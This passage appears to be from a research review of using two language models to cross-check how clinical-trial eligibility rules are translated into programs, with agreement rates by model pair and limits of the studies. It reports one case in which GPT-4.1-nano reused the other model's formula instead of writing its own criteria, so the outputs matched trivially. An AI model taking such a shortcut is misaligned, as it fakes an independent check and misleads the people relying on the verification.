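Maji's main experiment comes closest to measuring this. Both models read the original text of 96 clinical trials, without seeing each other's thresholds:

| Writes the criteria | Writes the program | Agreement | Direct contradiction |
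|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 42.7% |

The newer pair agreed less often than the older model did with itself. A mixed pair may expose more mistakes, but the extra disagreements could also be new errors, and there are no correct answers to check them against. The prompts also built in some disagreement by telling the first model to read literally and the second to infer what the trial intended. All the models also come from OpenAI.

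Even a real disagreement may be too broad to show which rule was mistranslated. When GPT-4.1-mini filled both roles, its outputs agreed on 33 of 42 trials with one to three conditions, but on only 2 of 13 with eight or more. Two translations of a whole manual will therefore almost never match, so comparing them rule by rule would be more useful.

In one trial, GPT-4.1-nano called the other model's formula in its program instead of writing its own criteria, so the two models' results matched perfectly. Maji caught this by searching for the formula's name, which would miss a less obvious shortcut.

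Amazon's service uses several models, but An and colleagues' comparison of three translations with one doesn't separate the effect of using different models from the effect of translating more than once. MANTRA allows a different model at every stage, but its researchers used GPT-5.4 throughout. None of these studies measures how many shared misreadings of an operating policy a model from a second developer would expose.
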